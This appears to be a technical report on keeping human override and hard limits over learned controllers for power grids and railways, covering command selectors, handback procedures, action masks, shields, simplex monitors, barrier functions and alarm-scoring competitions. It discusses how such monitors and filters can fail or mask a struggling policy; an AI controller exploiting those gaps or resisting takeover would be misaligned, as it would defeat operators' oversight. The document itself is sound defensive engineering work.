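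| More than 2 hours | Topology plan for the next day | Revised timetable for planned track work | Approval of a whole plan, with a second check before it starts | Compares several plans and consults colleagues or neighbouring operators |

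## Taking control from the learned controller and giving it back

Every form of supervision relies on an override that still works when the learned controller fails. The supervisor's command has to take priority over the controller's and reach the equipment without passing through the learned policy. The equipment has to confirm the result, and a safeguard has to prevent the controller from resuming until it is told to. Article 14(4)(d) and (e) of the AI Act require that people can override and stop a high-risk system, but leave the engineering to the provider.

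### Three levels of override

A supervisor can reject one action, suspend the controller in one area or switch it off everywhere. The smallest intervention that solves the problem is usually best. For example, an operator who doubts one switching operation in the north has no reason to take over congestion management in the south as well.

British railways have something close to these three levels in automatic route setting, which dates from the 1980s and involves no machine learning. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, explains that the software reads the timetable, sets routes for approaching trains and resolves conflicts between them. According to Open Rail Data Wiki's *Route setting*, the software sets routes by mimicking the requests a signaller would make, and the signalling system then checks that the track is clear. A signaller who takes over makes the same requests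 to the same signalling system and needs nothing from the software. A learned dispatcher should also make its requests through the signalling system, so that a signaller can take over without its help.

Forum posts give some idea of how signallers use the levels, though details differ between installations. Malcolmffc writes on a British railway forum that a signaller who overrides the original software for one train must then signal that train by hand for the rest of its schedule. A newer add-on lets signallers change a train's platform or order without removing it from automatic control. In *Our old friend ARS*, a discussion among users of the signalling simulator SimSig, one contributor says that real signallers learn the usual trouble spots and either block routes there with "reminders" or switch the software off for that sub-area.

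#### The path to the equipment

A sound design puts a command selector in front of the equipment, with separate inputs for the supervisor, the fallback controller and the learned controller. The selector is a short program with fixed rules. When the supervisor takes over, it stops accepting the learned controller's commands, deletes any still waiting and passes on the supervisor's. This requires no action by the learned controller and works even if that controller isn't running. If the learned controller's regular "still alive" signal stops, the selector treats it as switched off.

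Relays, interlocking and train protection keep priority over all people and controllers. A technician working at a substation should come next, because a remote command could kill them. The control room should follow, then the fallback controller and finally the learned controller. The rule is simpler on a train, where a command to brake can take priority whoever gives it, whereas no single command is always the cautious one on a grid.

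Confirmation should come from the breaker or the points, because a message that the controller has received a stop command doesn't prove that the equipment has stopped moving. The equipment may still carry out a command the selector sent just before the takeover, so the display has to show that command until its result is known.

| Level | Who has priority | Path to the equipment | Confirmation | What prevents a return |
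|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one action | Supervisor, for that action | Selector drops the command; any replacement goes straight to the breaker or interlocking | Position reported by the equipment; action listed as blocked | Block on the resulting topology or route until a person lifts it |
| Suspend one area | Supervisor, for all equipment in the area | Selector ignores the controller's commands to that equipment | List of suspended equipment and cancelled commands | Lock that survives a software restart |
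| Switch off everywhere | Supervisor, then the fallback controller | Selector disconnects the controller and, if required, connects the fallback | Name of the source now in control, with its status | Controller stays off after a restart; a person must carry out the handback procedure |

#### Keeping the controller from resuming

The controller may propose a rejected action again at its next step unless something blocks it. Blocking only that action may not be enough, because at a substation with two busbars, a second action with the busbars swapped has the same electrical result. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, cut the 405 switching actions on a 14-substation grid to 203 by removing these duplicates. The block should therefore cover the resulting topology, whichever command produces it. A temporary rule in the action filter can do this.

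Locks can also surprise the people who set them. In *ARS not clearing signals*, KymriskaDraken (2016) describes cancelling two routes in SimSig to protect a level crossing, then removing the reminders and switching automatic route setting back on for the area. The software still waited for a manual request before setting the route for the next train, because the lock on the cancelled route remained after the area's suspension ended. The user reported this as a possible fault. When a supervisor lifts a large override, the display should list any smaller ones that remain.

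Suspending part of a controller may make the rest of it perform worse, because the policy learned to act with all its parts working. The nearest evidence comes from *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), in which controllers were trained alongside a fixed rule that returned substations to their normal configuration when the lines were lightly loaded. One version survived 93% of the simulated time with the rule and 59% without it, while a controller trained without the rule survived 87%. A company should therefore test each partial suspension it intends to allow, and switch the whole controller off if the remainder performs badly.

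### Choosing a safe state

Stopping is usually safe for a train, but there are bad places to do it, such as a smoke-filled tunnel, a level crossing, or a short section of overhead line without power, where an electric train might be unable to start again. A supervisor therefore needs one command that brakes immediately and another that transfers control while the train continues to a better place. If nobody on board can drive, the fallback controller needs a map of the stretches where it should avoid stopping.

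When a rescheduling tool is halted, trains keep running on the last plan and the interlocking still keeps them apart. The plan soon goes out of date, so the danger is delay. Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* describes a London route where a long stop at Elephant & Castle leaves three minutes to decide whether the next train from London Bridge should go first. The planning software detects the delay but cannot revise the plan within its last five minutes, so the signaller is supposed to notice and give the other train priority by hand. If a dispatcher halts such a tool completely, staff must make every such decision by hand.

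Nobody can bring a grid to a stand, so the company has to choose among three responses:

- **Hold the present topology.** This needs no switching, and it suits a lightly loaded grid or a case in which the measurements themselves are in doubt. It does nothing about an existing overload.
- **Return to a reference topology.** This is usually the normal configuration, with no substations split. Operators know it well, but returning can take several switching operations, and the splits may be what is keeping a line within its limit.
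- **Start a fallback controller.** This can relieve an overload, but it needs trustworthy measurements and must itself be ready to run.

Researchers let their controllers return to the reference topology only when the grid is lightly loaded. In *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023), the controller searches for an action to reduce the load when a line reaches 90% of its limit, but evaluates a return only when every line is below 80%. It then simulates both staying and returning, and picks the better result. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025), the controller returns only if doing so would not push a line above 80%.

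Returning to the reference topology is therefore a poor first response to an emergency. A sensible order is to hold while the supervisor checks the measurements, start the fallback controller if a line is overloaded, and return to the reference topology once the loading has fallen. If there are only seconds to act, the company has to choose the response beforehand and let the selector start it.

### Bumpless transfer

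Control engineers call a transfer bumpless if the change of controller causes no jump in the command to the equipment. Suppose a simple fallback controller takes over a train's speed. It calculates the traction u from the speed error e (the target speed minus the actual speed) and a memory term I, which builds up as long as the error lasts:

$$u = Ke + I$$

The train is climbing a hill at 70% traction, 2 km/h below its target. If K is 5% per km/h and the memory term starts at zero, the fallback controller commands 10% and the train lurches. To avoid this, the software sets the memory term at the moment of transfer so that the new output equals the old one, u₀:

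$$I_0 = u_0 - Ke_0 = 70\% - 10\% = 60\%$$

The fallback controller then starts at 70% and adjusts from there. It also has to keep updating this value while on standby. If it runs disconnected from the train, its output never corrects the error, so its memory term can keep growing and it might command full traction when the supervisor switches to it.

The fallback controller should not match the learned controller's current output when that output is dangerous. If the learned controller is accelerating a train towards an obstacle, the fallback controller should brake at once, even if that makes the switch abrupt.

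The same method works for a generator's voltage setting but not for topology, since a breaker is either open or closed. For topology, a bumpless transfer means the fallback controller starts from the grid's current topology and switches nothing at the moment of takeover. It needs the current breaker positions, the time since each breaker last operated and any outstanding orders to power stations. If it started from the reference topology instead, it might plan its first action for a configuration the grid is no longer in.

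### Taking over halfway through a plan

In an invented case with three lines, line A is overloaded and the learned controller begins a two-step plan. The first step splits one substation and moves power from line A to line B. The second splits another substation and moves some of that power to line C. One minute after the first step takes effect, the supervisor takes over.

Line A can stay overloaded for 15 minutes and had used six of them before the first step relieved it. Line B can stay overloaded for 10 minutes and has used one. Each switching operation takes effect after three minutes. The calculation uses the cautious assumption that line A does not cool down while it is relieved.

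| Situation | Line A | Line B | Line C | Minutes from takeover until a line trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 108% | 85% | 70% | – |
| At takeover, after step 1 | 88% | 110% | 72% | 9 |
| Complete: carry out step 2 | 91% | 94% | 90% | No trip expected |
| Hold: change nothing | 88% | 110% | 72% | 9 |
| Reverse: undo step 1 immediately | 108% | 85% | 70% | 12 |

Only completing the plan removes the overload, and the supervisor has six minutes to start it. With the plan complete, all three lines would carry at least 90% of their limits, so the supervisor still has to check the N-1 rule.

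Reversing brings back the original overload but gives the supervisor three more minutes. Suppose a nearby power station could relieve either line by changing its output, which takes eight minutes. The supervisor would have four minutes from the takeover to order the change after reversing, but only one after holding. A plain stop button would hold, which makes it the worst of the three choices here.

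The right choice also depends on why the supervisor took over. If the controller's software has frozen but its plan was sound, the supervisor should complete the plan. If a crew has just reported that the breaker needed for step 2 is faulty, the supervisor should reverse and call the power station.

Completing a sequence that the controller has started also requires someone to know the second step. A learned policy may never have produced a written plan, because it chooses the second action only after observing the new state. The company can require the software to simulate ahead and record the expected next steps, along with a tested way to return to the starting state, before it carries out the first step.

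#### Plans that are safe to interrupt

Avoiding intermediate overloads altogether is better. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (Morsy, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem on a five-node test grid, where the cheapest arrangement requires splitting a substation and changing the power stations' output. Changing the output first loads one line to 112% of its limit, while splitting the substation first loads another to 105%.

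Their solution is to set the power stations to an intermediate output that suits both topologies, split the substation, and then set the final output. The controller takes one action per step, so an operator can confirm each action before the next begins. A supervisor who takes over between steps can pause there without leaving a line overloaded. Sometimes no single output suits both topologies, so the plan has to pass through other topologies.

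Keeping the intermediate steps safe makes plans longer. On a 118-node grid, Morsy and colleagues' plan cut operating costs by 18.4% but needed six switching operations and 42 changes of output. It took about an hour to calculate on a laptop. For two of the ten test grids, a simpler planner that skipped the full power-flow check produced plans that could not be carried out within the limits.

This method suits a plan prepared the day before better than an emergency with ten minutes left. It also doesn't enforce the N-1 rule between steps or model the brief disturbance that switching causes.

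### What falling back costs

Tests on simulated grids give a rough estimate of how much survival time each response loses, and doing nothing loses most of it. In tests by Zetto and colleagues, a 14-substation grid left alone survived an average of 2.9 days out of 28, or 10.5% of the time. A well-tuned learned controller kept it running 91.8% of the time, and one that also searched ahead kept it running 98.4% of the time. Hassouna and colleagues found that a 118-substation grid left alone survived a median of 19 hours out of a week.

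Both grids started in the reference topology, but a supervisor who holds during a congested afternoon starts from whatever topology the controller has built and may have only minutes to act.

A rule-based fallback controller does far better than doing nothing. The usual type, a greedy controller, waits until a line's loading passes a threshold, simulates every action on its list one step ahead, and picks the one that keeps the highest line loading as low as possible. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) compared this kind of search with learned controllers, as did three of the earlier studies.

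| Study and grid | Measure | Greedy rules | Best learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehna and colleagues, part of a 118-node grid | Score: doing nothing gets 0, surviving every scenario at least 80 | 48.9 | 49.1 |
| Hassouna and colleagues, 118 substations | Median survival in a seven-day test | 3.5 days | 4.5 days |
| Van der Sar and colleagues, 14 substations, with an opponent disconnecting lines | Share of the time survived | 9.0–9.9% | 8.6% |
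| Dogoulis and Cordy, 36 substations | Average reward | 158,549 | 149,963 |

The difference Lehna and colleagues found was not statistically significant. Their rules also included an N-1 check and a return to the reference topology, and scored only 38.4 without them. In the study by Hassouna and colleagues, the best learned controller imitated simulated results and did not use reinforcement learning. The best reinforcement-learning controller lasted 4.4 days, still about a quarter longer than the greedy rules. Van der Sar and colleagues also tested the 14-substation grid without an opponent, and their best learned controllers did not beat the greedy rules there either.

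Dogoulis and Cordy also tested a 118-node grid, where a specialised controller with many hand-built safety features lasted 718 of 2,017 steps. Their own learned controller lasted 435 steps and a standard one lasted 113. The specialised controller builds on earlier competition entries, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of rules from that of learning, but it does suggest that engineering for a particular grid can matter more than the choice of learning method.

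The results suggest that a company with a good rule-based controller on standby loses little by switching to it, and on some grids loses nothing. This is a strong reason to build one, because supervisors will hesitate to switch off a controller if the alternative is much worse. But each study ran its controllers separately from the start of a scenario, so none measured what happens when one takes over from another in the middle of a crisis. When an opponent kept disconnecting lines, neither type of controller lasted even a tenth of the time.

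#### Speed and independence

Learned controllers are much faster than greedy search. On the 36-substation grid, the learned controller took 0.9 milliseconds per step and the greedy search took 184. That difference hardly matters to an operator who has ten minutes, but it grows with the size of the grid and the number of checks. Hassouna and colleagues used a list of 2,030 actions on a grid with 186 lines, so a full N-1 check of every action would need about 378,000 power-flow calculations. Their N-1 version checks only the ten actions that the neural network ranks highest. A fallback controller has no such ranking, so engineers should give it a short list of actions that they have already tested.

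The fallback controller can also share a fault with the learned one, because both may read the same line measurements and use the same simulator. If a wrong measurement caused the action that led to the takeover, a fallback that uses greedy search will act on the same error. The control room should then make no changes until it has checked the measurements another way, and then switch by hand.

#### Redispatch only

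Some companies may prefer to stop switching substations and rely on redispatch, which is simple and familiar but costs more. In competition tests by Fuxjäger and colleagues, a controller limited to redispatch kept the grid running in 75% of cases, against 82% when it worked with a learned topology controller. Adding the topology controller also cut redispatch costs by 60%, so going back to redispatch alone would raise those costs to about 2.5 times as much. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators would avoid some of the less useful switching.

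#### Manual control on the railway

The main drawback of manual control in a rail control room is the extra work. Balfe and colleagues asked experienced signallers to run a simulated area by hand, with fixed automatic routes for trains on a usual path, and with full automatic route setting. The signallers reported less workload as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted running. Their results also varied least with full automation, so performance under manual control depends more on who is on shift.

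In an earlier study by the same group, automation did not relieve signallers during disruption, so the benefit is less certain when a takeover is most likely. The middle level looks like a promising fallback. Fixed routes need no timetable or conflict-solving software, and in the experiment they brought much of the benefit. The signaller intervenes only for trains that should go another way.

### Giving control back

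Handback can be riskier than it looks, because the learned controller returns to a situation that people have changed in its absence. It may still hold an old plan or undo what the supervisor has just done. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers transfers of control in general terms, but the conditions have to come from the particular system. For a grid controller, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Find the cause.** The supervisor records why the takeover happened and confirms that the cause has gone. If nobody knows the cause, the controller stays off.
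2. **Wait for a margin.** The loading must stay well below the level that prompted the takeover, for example under 80% for half an hour if the takeover came at 95%. In one scenario, the rule-based controller that Lehna and colleagues tested switched erratically, possibly because the loading was fluctuating around its 90% threshold.
3. **Update the controller.** It discards its old plan and reads the present topology, any maintenance work and the blocks that are still in force. Its state must lie within the range that the company has tested.
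4. **Preview its first actions.** The controller runs without being connected to the equipment and displays what it would do. The supervisor looks in particular for actions that reverse the manual ones.
5. **Return control in stages.** The supervisor reconnects one area at a time, starting in approval mode, and a person confirms each stage. Neither a timer nor the controller itself can start the handback.

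On the railway, the preview of what the software will do after handback matters most. *ARS Operation* (GeoffM, 2012) explains that a signaller can return a train to automatic route setting if it is still on the same line of route, even on a different track. The software will then try to put the train back on its planned path as soon as it can, which may be undesirable. A dispatcher who has moved a train to another track to pass a breakdown needs to see that the software will try to move it back before returning it to automatic control.

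## Setting limits the learned controller cannot cross

Spain's grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large trip in April 2025, too quickly for an operator to take over. When nobody can act in time, protection has to come from limits that engineers set beforehand and the learned controller cannot change, as recital 73 of the AI Act recommends. Engineers can hide forbidden actions from the controller, check each action it proposes, switch to a simpler controller when danger is near, or restrict how fast the system may approach a limit.

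### Masking forbidden actions

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. At each step, a fixed rule marks every action as permitted or forbidden. The software sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest to total 100%. Suppose the policy gives four switching operations probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the rule forbids the first because a crew is working at that substation. The mask reduces its probability to zero and raises the others to 60%, 30% and 10%.

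Masks work well for limits that engineers can list, such as substations under maintenance or breakers that have switched too recently. Grid researchers also shorten the list of actions because there are too many topologies to learn from. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) mentions precomputing a smaller set of actions through extensive simulation. A short list is easier to test in advance, but it may omit the only action that would relieve an unusual overload.

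Masks become harder to design when several controllers act at once. If two trains, each with its own learned controller, approach a single-track section from opposite ends, either may enter if the other waits. But a mask that has to be safe whatever the other train does must forbid entry, so neither train moves. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) give each controller an obligation, for example that one always gives way, and design the other masks on the assumption that it is met. A program checks the whole set of obligations before training begins. In three of their six simulated environments, no set of independent masks could satisfy the safety rule. In the others, which include Flatland, independent masks existed but earned less reward than masks built on obligations. Real railways avoid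 the problem by using an interlocking that covers both trains.

### Checking each action before it takes effect

An action filter works after the policy has chosen. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call both masks and filters "shields". Their filter works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action, or preferably a ranked list of actions.
2. The filter uses a model of the physical system to work out what each action could lead to.
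3. It passes on the highest-ranked action that is safe.
4. If every proposed action is unsafe, it substitutes a safe one of its own.

A company can add such a filter to a controller it has bought, because the filter needs no change to the policy.

Defining "safe" is harder, because an action can be harmless now and make harm unavoidable later. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank whose valve lets in up to two litres a second and, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. At 95 litres, a filter that checked only one second ahead would predict 97 litres and allow the valve to open, but the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close. Their filter forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. To find this limit, their program works backwards from an overflow to every state in which an overflow has become unavoidable, and blocks only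 the actions that could lead to those states.

The tank and its rules produce 602 states to check. A transmission grid has far too many states to check this way, so grid filters usually simulate only the next step or a few steps. They can approve an action that looks safe but leads to a state with no safe action left. Some newer methods accept a small, stated probability of harm, but *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still needs a finite model with known safety dynamics.

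### Switching to a verified controller

Lui Sha proposed a different arrangement, called "simplex", in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover it. Unlike an action filter, which replaces one action and leaves the learned controller in charge, the monitor transfers full control to the simple controller.

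The main advantage is that engineers only have to verify the monitor and the simple controller. They don't have to explain the neural network.

The monitor must hand control to the fallback controller early enough for it to prevent the failure. Suppose an overloaded line will trip after ten minutes, and the fallback controller needs two switching operations of three minutes each to relieve it. The fallback controller must then start within four minutes of the overload. If the monitor reads the grid only every five minutes, it may not detect the overload until five minutes after it begins, and the line would trip a minute before the remedy took effect. The monitor has to read the grid more often or hand over control when a forecast first shows the overload.

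On a train, the simple controller can be the brake, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, but grids have no equivalent. The greedy fallback controllers described earlier match learned ones in several tests, but those results do not amount to verification. A simplex arrangement that relies on one of these controllers can fail whenever the fallback fails.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly a system may approach a boundary. Engineers choose a function h of the state x that is positive when the system is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter permits a command u only if:

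$$\dot{h}(x,u) \geq -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin h changes under that command, and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. The inequality lets the margin shrink quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but not at all at the boundary, where h is zero. A system that starts on the safe side and always satisfies the inequality therefore never crosses the boundary.

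For a train, let d be the distance to the point where it must stop, v its speed and b the braking rate it can rely on. The margin is the distance left over after braking:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The inequality then becomes an upper limit on the acceleration a:

$$a \leq b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

A train travelling at 160 km/h, with a braking rate of 0.7 m/s² and α set to 0.1 per second, has a margin of 589 metres when it is 2,000 metres from the stopping point. The learned controller may then accelerate at up to 0.23 m/s². At 1,500 metres and the same speed, the margin is 89 metres, and the train must brake at 0.56 m/s² or harder. When the margin reaches zero, it must brake at the full 0.7 m/s². If the learned controller commands less braking than the limit requires, the filter substitutes the limit.

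This example assumes that the brakes respond at once. *Koopman-based NMPC for Virtually Coupled Train Control System* (2026), a study of trains that follow each other closely without a physical coupling, includes a reaction delay and a minimum distance in its rule against collisions. At 160 km/h, a train travels 89 metres during a two-second delay, which is the entire margin at 1,500 metres. Limited braking force matters too, and *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), which sets out the theory, has a section on such limits.

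The method suits a train's speed or a generator's voltage setting because these change gradually, but opening a breaker makes line loadings jump. For switching, engineers can instead compare the margin before and after each step. They can require, for example, that no action use more than half of the spare capacity on the most heavily loaded line.

### Screening a grid action against every outage

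A filter for topology actions should enforce the N-1 rule. It first simulates the grid with the proposed action in place, then recalculates the flows with each line, transformer and generator removed one at a time. The action passes if all the results stay within limits.

For k candidate actions, N elements, t seconds per calculation and p processors that share the work evenly, the screening time is:

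$$T = \frac{k\,(N+1)\,t}{p}$$

The table uses illustrative times of 10 milliseconds per calculation for a grid with 186 elements and 50 milliseconds for one with 2,000. A company would need to measure its own times.

| Elements | Candidate actions | Power-flow calculations | One processor | 32 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 186 | 1 | 187 | 1.9 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,001 | 100 seconds | 3 seconds |
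| 2,000 | 10 | 20,010 | 17 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,002,000 | 56 hours | 1.7 hours |

Screening the policy's ten highest-ranked actions is practical for an operator with ten minutes, but it would have taken longer than the final cascade in Spain. Engineers can speed up the screening by using a linear approximation to select the worst outages for full calculation, but the usual approximation ignores voltage, and the problem in Spain was voltage.

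After a line trips, the grid may already violate the N-1 rule, and there may be no single action that restores compliance. A filter that rejects every action that leaves the grid in violation would then also block the first steps towards fixing it. A better rule is to accept an action if it overloads no line now and leaves the grid less exposed to outages than doing nothing would. The filter should warn human operators but not block them, because they may have a good reason to accept a brief violation.

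### Train protection as the outer limit

Many European lines use the European Train Control System (ETCS), which enforces a braking curve whether a person or a learned controller is driving. ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), a guide from the EU's railway agency, explains the calculation. The on-board computer starts with the deceleration that the emergency brake achieves under reference conditions. It reduces this figure to allow for variation between brakes and for wet rails, and then corrects for the slope:

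$$A_{safe} = A_{nominal} \times K_{dry} \times K_{wet} + A_{gradient}$$

In ERA's high-speed example, the two correction factors reduce the braking to between 70% and 75% of its nominal value. Several times a second, the computer calculates the last point at which it could apply the emergency brake. The calculation allows for the train going faster than its measured speed and accelerating until the brakes take effect.

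The examples below are for a 1% downhill slope. The distances run back from the point where the train must stop.

| Train | Speed | First indication to the driver | Emergency brake intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed | 300 km/h | 7,513 m | 6,430 m |
| Three-coach passenger | 160 km/h | 2,107 m | 1,529 m |
| Freight with slow-acting brakes | 100 km/h | 2,189 m | 1,531 m |

The freight train needs as much room to stop as a passenger train going 60 km/h faster. A learned controller trained on passenger trains could badly misjudge that distance, but ETCS would still apply the brake at the right point if it had correct data about the train.

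ETCS works like a simplex arrangement whose simple controller is the emergency brake. Its main weakness is the brake itself. The on-board equipment must not fail dangerously more than once in a billion hours, but ERA stresses that this target covers only whether the equipment commands the brake, not how well the train then slows down. Braking on wet rails remains extremely difficult to model. ETCS also supervises only speed and distance limits, so it does not react to a person on the track.

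### Conditions for each guarantee

Each mechanism gives a real guarantee, but only under certain conditions.

| Mechanism | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | The policy never chooses a forbidden action | The rule covers every dangerous action in the present state, and at least one action remains |
| Action filter that works backwards from harm | The system never enters a state defined as unsafe | The real system does only what the model allows, and a safe action exists at the start |
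| Grid filter with outage screening | No predicted overload after the action or any single outage | The grid model and breaker positions are right, some action passes, and no second element fails |
| Simplex arrangement | The system stays where the fallback controller can recover it | The fallback is verified for those states, and the monitor has correct measurements and switches in time |
| Control barrier function | The safety margin never falls below zero | The equation of motion, the available force and the delays are right |
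| ETCS | The brake command comes in time to stop before the limit | Position, speed and brake data are right, and the signalling covers the hazard |

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their filter can allow a violation only after the real system has done something that the model excludes. In the tank example, this would happen if water flowed in at three litres a second. From then on, the filter permits every action because the model gives it no basis for blocking any. A company should treat this mismatch as an alarm and trigger a takeover. In a grid, the equivalent mismatch is a clear difference between measured and simulated flows after a switching operation.

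Wrong measurements are harder to detect. If a closed breaker is recorded as open, the filter will check the action against the wrong grid configuration and may approve an unsafe action.

### Violations and lost performance in experiments

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* describes a filter that simulates each action one step ahead and rejects any that would push a line over its limit. In tests where a line was disconnected on a 14-substation grid, a standard learned controller without the filter lasted an average of 50 steps out of 200, and the highest line loading averaged 121% of the limit. With the filter, it lasted 158 steps, but the highest loading still averaged 114%. The filter rejected about 24 actions per run.

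The remaining overloads show why a safe action is needed. An outage can overload a line before the controller does anything, and in the version in the paper's appendix, the filter replaces a rejected action with no action. This keeps the rejected action from making the overload worse but doesn't relieve it. A two-level controller with the same filter lasted all 200 steps with a peak loading of 85% and only one rejection in every four runs, so better proposals helped more than the filter did. On the larger grid, a standard controller without a filter also survived every step. These figures are rough, because the paper gives the filter's limit as 100% in one place and 98% in another. The paper also doesn't screen for outages.

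A filter that keeps a train within the speed limit does not ensure that it arrives on time. In *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, Zhao (2023) simulated metro trains on 16 runs between stations in Chengdu, using two learning algorithms and a filter against speeding. No train exceeded the speed limit, but the average journey took longer than planned in 30 of the 32 combinations of run and algorithm. In five, it was more than 30 seconds late, beyond the margin that the plan allowed. When Zhao moved a trained controller to a different section with the filter still active, one run took 1,147 seconds instead of 276.

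Zhao also found that, with an ordinary filter, one of the algorithms needed between 18 and 104 corrections per run on average. Choosing better replacement actions and adding a second learning module reduced this to less than one. Most decisions took under 0.02 seconds, well within the usual control cycle of 0.2 seconds.

Recent railway experiments provide less information about safety. *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (Sophia University, 2026) describes a learned speed controller with a filter that overrides commands that would break a speed limit or make it impossible to brake in time. In simulation, the controller's energy use came close to the theoretical minimum, but the announcement gives no violation rates. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) reports Flatland tests of rescheduling controllers that mask moves according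 to the available routes and nearby conflicts. With 80 trains, no more than four on average ended up permanently blocked, but only about half reached their destinations. Many of the rest never departed because the software held them back until too little time remained. The researchers did not test the system without masks, so the masks' contribution is unclear.

### Whether limits make human override less necessary

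The best argument for relying on limits is speed, since a filter can check a command to a train in a fraction of a second. It also works equally well at any hour, and engineers can test it on millions of recorded cases before connecting it. Railways already accept this argument for speeding, where they depend on train protection rather than a second person watching the driver.

The usual objection is that limits cover only the hazards someone foresaw. For example, Zhao's filter has no rule about people on the track. A grid filter that checks only line loadings would have allowed switching operations that raised the voltage in Spain.

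This reply is convincing for hazards that develop over minutes or hours. An operator can react to a strange pattern, such as the oscillations in Spain, without having a rule for it. The reply is much weaker for hazards that are both unforeseen and fast, because a supervisor is unlikely to stop those either. The best protection against them is to let the controller do less, with fewer substations to switch or a lower top speed. This reduces performance, but it limits the damage even from failures nobody predicted.

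Strong limits can let a supervisor watch less closely, but they don't remove the need for an override. They can also hide a failing policy. A metro train whose filter corrects it 100 times per run may seem to its supervisor to need no correction, until it meets a hazard that the filter doesn't cover. The supervisor's display should therefore show how often the filter intervenes and whether the rate is rising.

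## Getting the supervisor's attention in time

By the time filter interventions increase, a learned controller is already struggling. A supervisor who needs nine minutes to understand and fix a problem needs earlier warning, so researchers have tried to make controllers signal when they are likely to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes passive signals from active ones. A passive signal is a confidence level beside each proposal, which the operator has to notice. An active signal interrupts the operator. This removes the need for constant watching, which may be physiologically impossible, but each interruption takes attention from other work.

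### The 2021 competition

RTE tested active signals in the 2021 round of its competition series, which attracted 100 participants. Their controllers ran a third of a standard 118-node grid through 24 simulated weeks in five-minute steps. About once a day, at a random time, an "opponent" program disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours, choosing heavily loaded lines more often. A run ended as soon as any customer lost supply.

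An alarm had to specify one of three areas of the grid and contained no other information. No one responded to alarms, and raising one changed nothing in the simulation, so the competition measured whether warnings came at the right time and place, but not whether people could use them.

To stop controllers from raising alarms constantly, the organisers gave each one an attention budget α, which stood for the operator's patience:

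$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{after an alarm} \\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t + \mu) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The increment μ increased the budget by 1.5 a day, so a controller needed 16 hours to regain one alarm. It could raise at most three alarms in a row, and none when its budget was below 1.

The organisers considered 35 minutes the ideal warning. If a controller failed m minutes after its alarm, it scored:

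$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{|35 - m|}{25}\right) \times F$$

F was 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. An alarm did not count if it came more than an hour before the failure, or in the last ten minutes, when an operator would have no time to study the problem. An alarm that named the right area 20 minutes before the failure would earn 40 points, but the scores that Marot and colleagues list for individual runs fit a squared penalty for bad timing, which would give this alarm 64. A failure without a valid alarm lost 200 points, and a week without a failure earned 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

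The two best controllers each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures. In the other three, its alarm came ten minutes before the collapse, just too late to count. The runner-up gave a valid alarm before four of its eight failures. The alarms were worse on location than on timing, and only one of the nine valid alarms earned full marks for naming the right area.

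The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them relieved an existing overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more directly, using a model trained to judge when an alarm was appropriate. It raised 0.78 alarms a day, compared with the winner's 0.63. Its budget was below 1 for 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one week, the runner-up used up its budget more than an hour before it failed.

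Given these rates and the lengths of the runs, the winner must have raised about 80 alarms in total and the runner-up about 105. Some of the alarms that weren't followed by a failure may still have been reasonable, because the controller got through a real danger. But these alarms did not affect the score, since a week without a failure earned 100 points however often the controller had interrupted its imaginary operator.

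Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on 24 scenarios, all of which ended in failure. One rule raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios when no controller acted, but in only 10 when a capable rule-based controller was running the grid. A second rule, which also simulated the loss of each vulnerable line, gave valid warnings in 21 and 13 scenarios respectively. Warnings are harder to design for a good controller because it handles the obvious problems and fails for less obvious reasons.

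### Alerts since 2021

In the 2023 competition, RTE changed the question. A random line loss can bring down a grid within minutes, and no controller can predict it. Controllers therefore had to state beforehand which line losses they could not handle. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the points awarded after each attack on a line:

| | Grid survives the next hour | Grid collapses within the hour |
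|---|---|---|
| Alert before the line was lost | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

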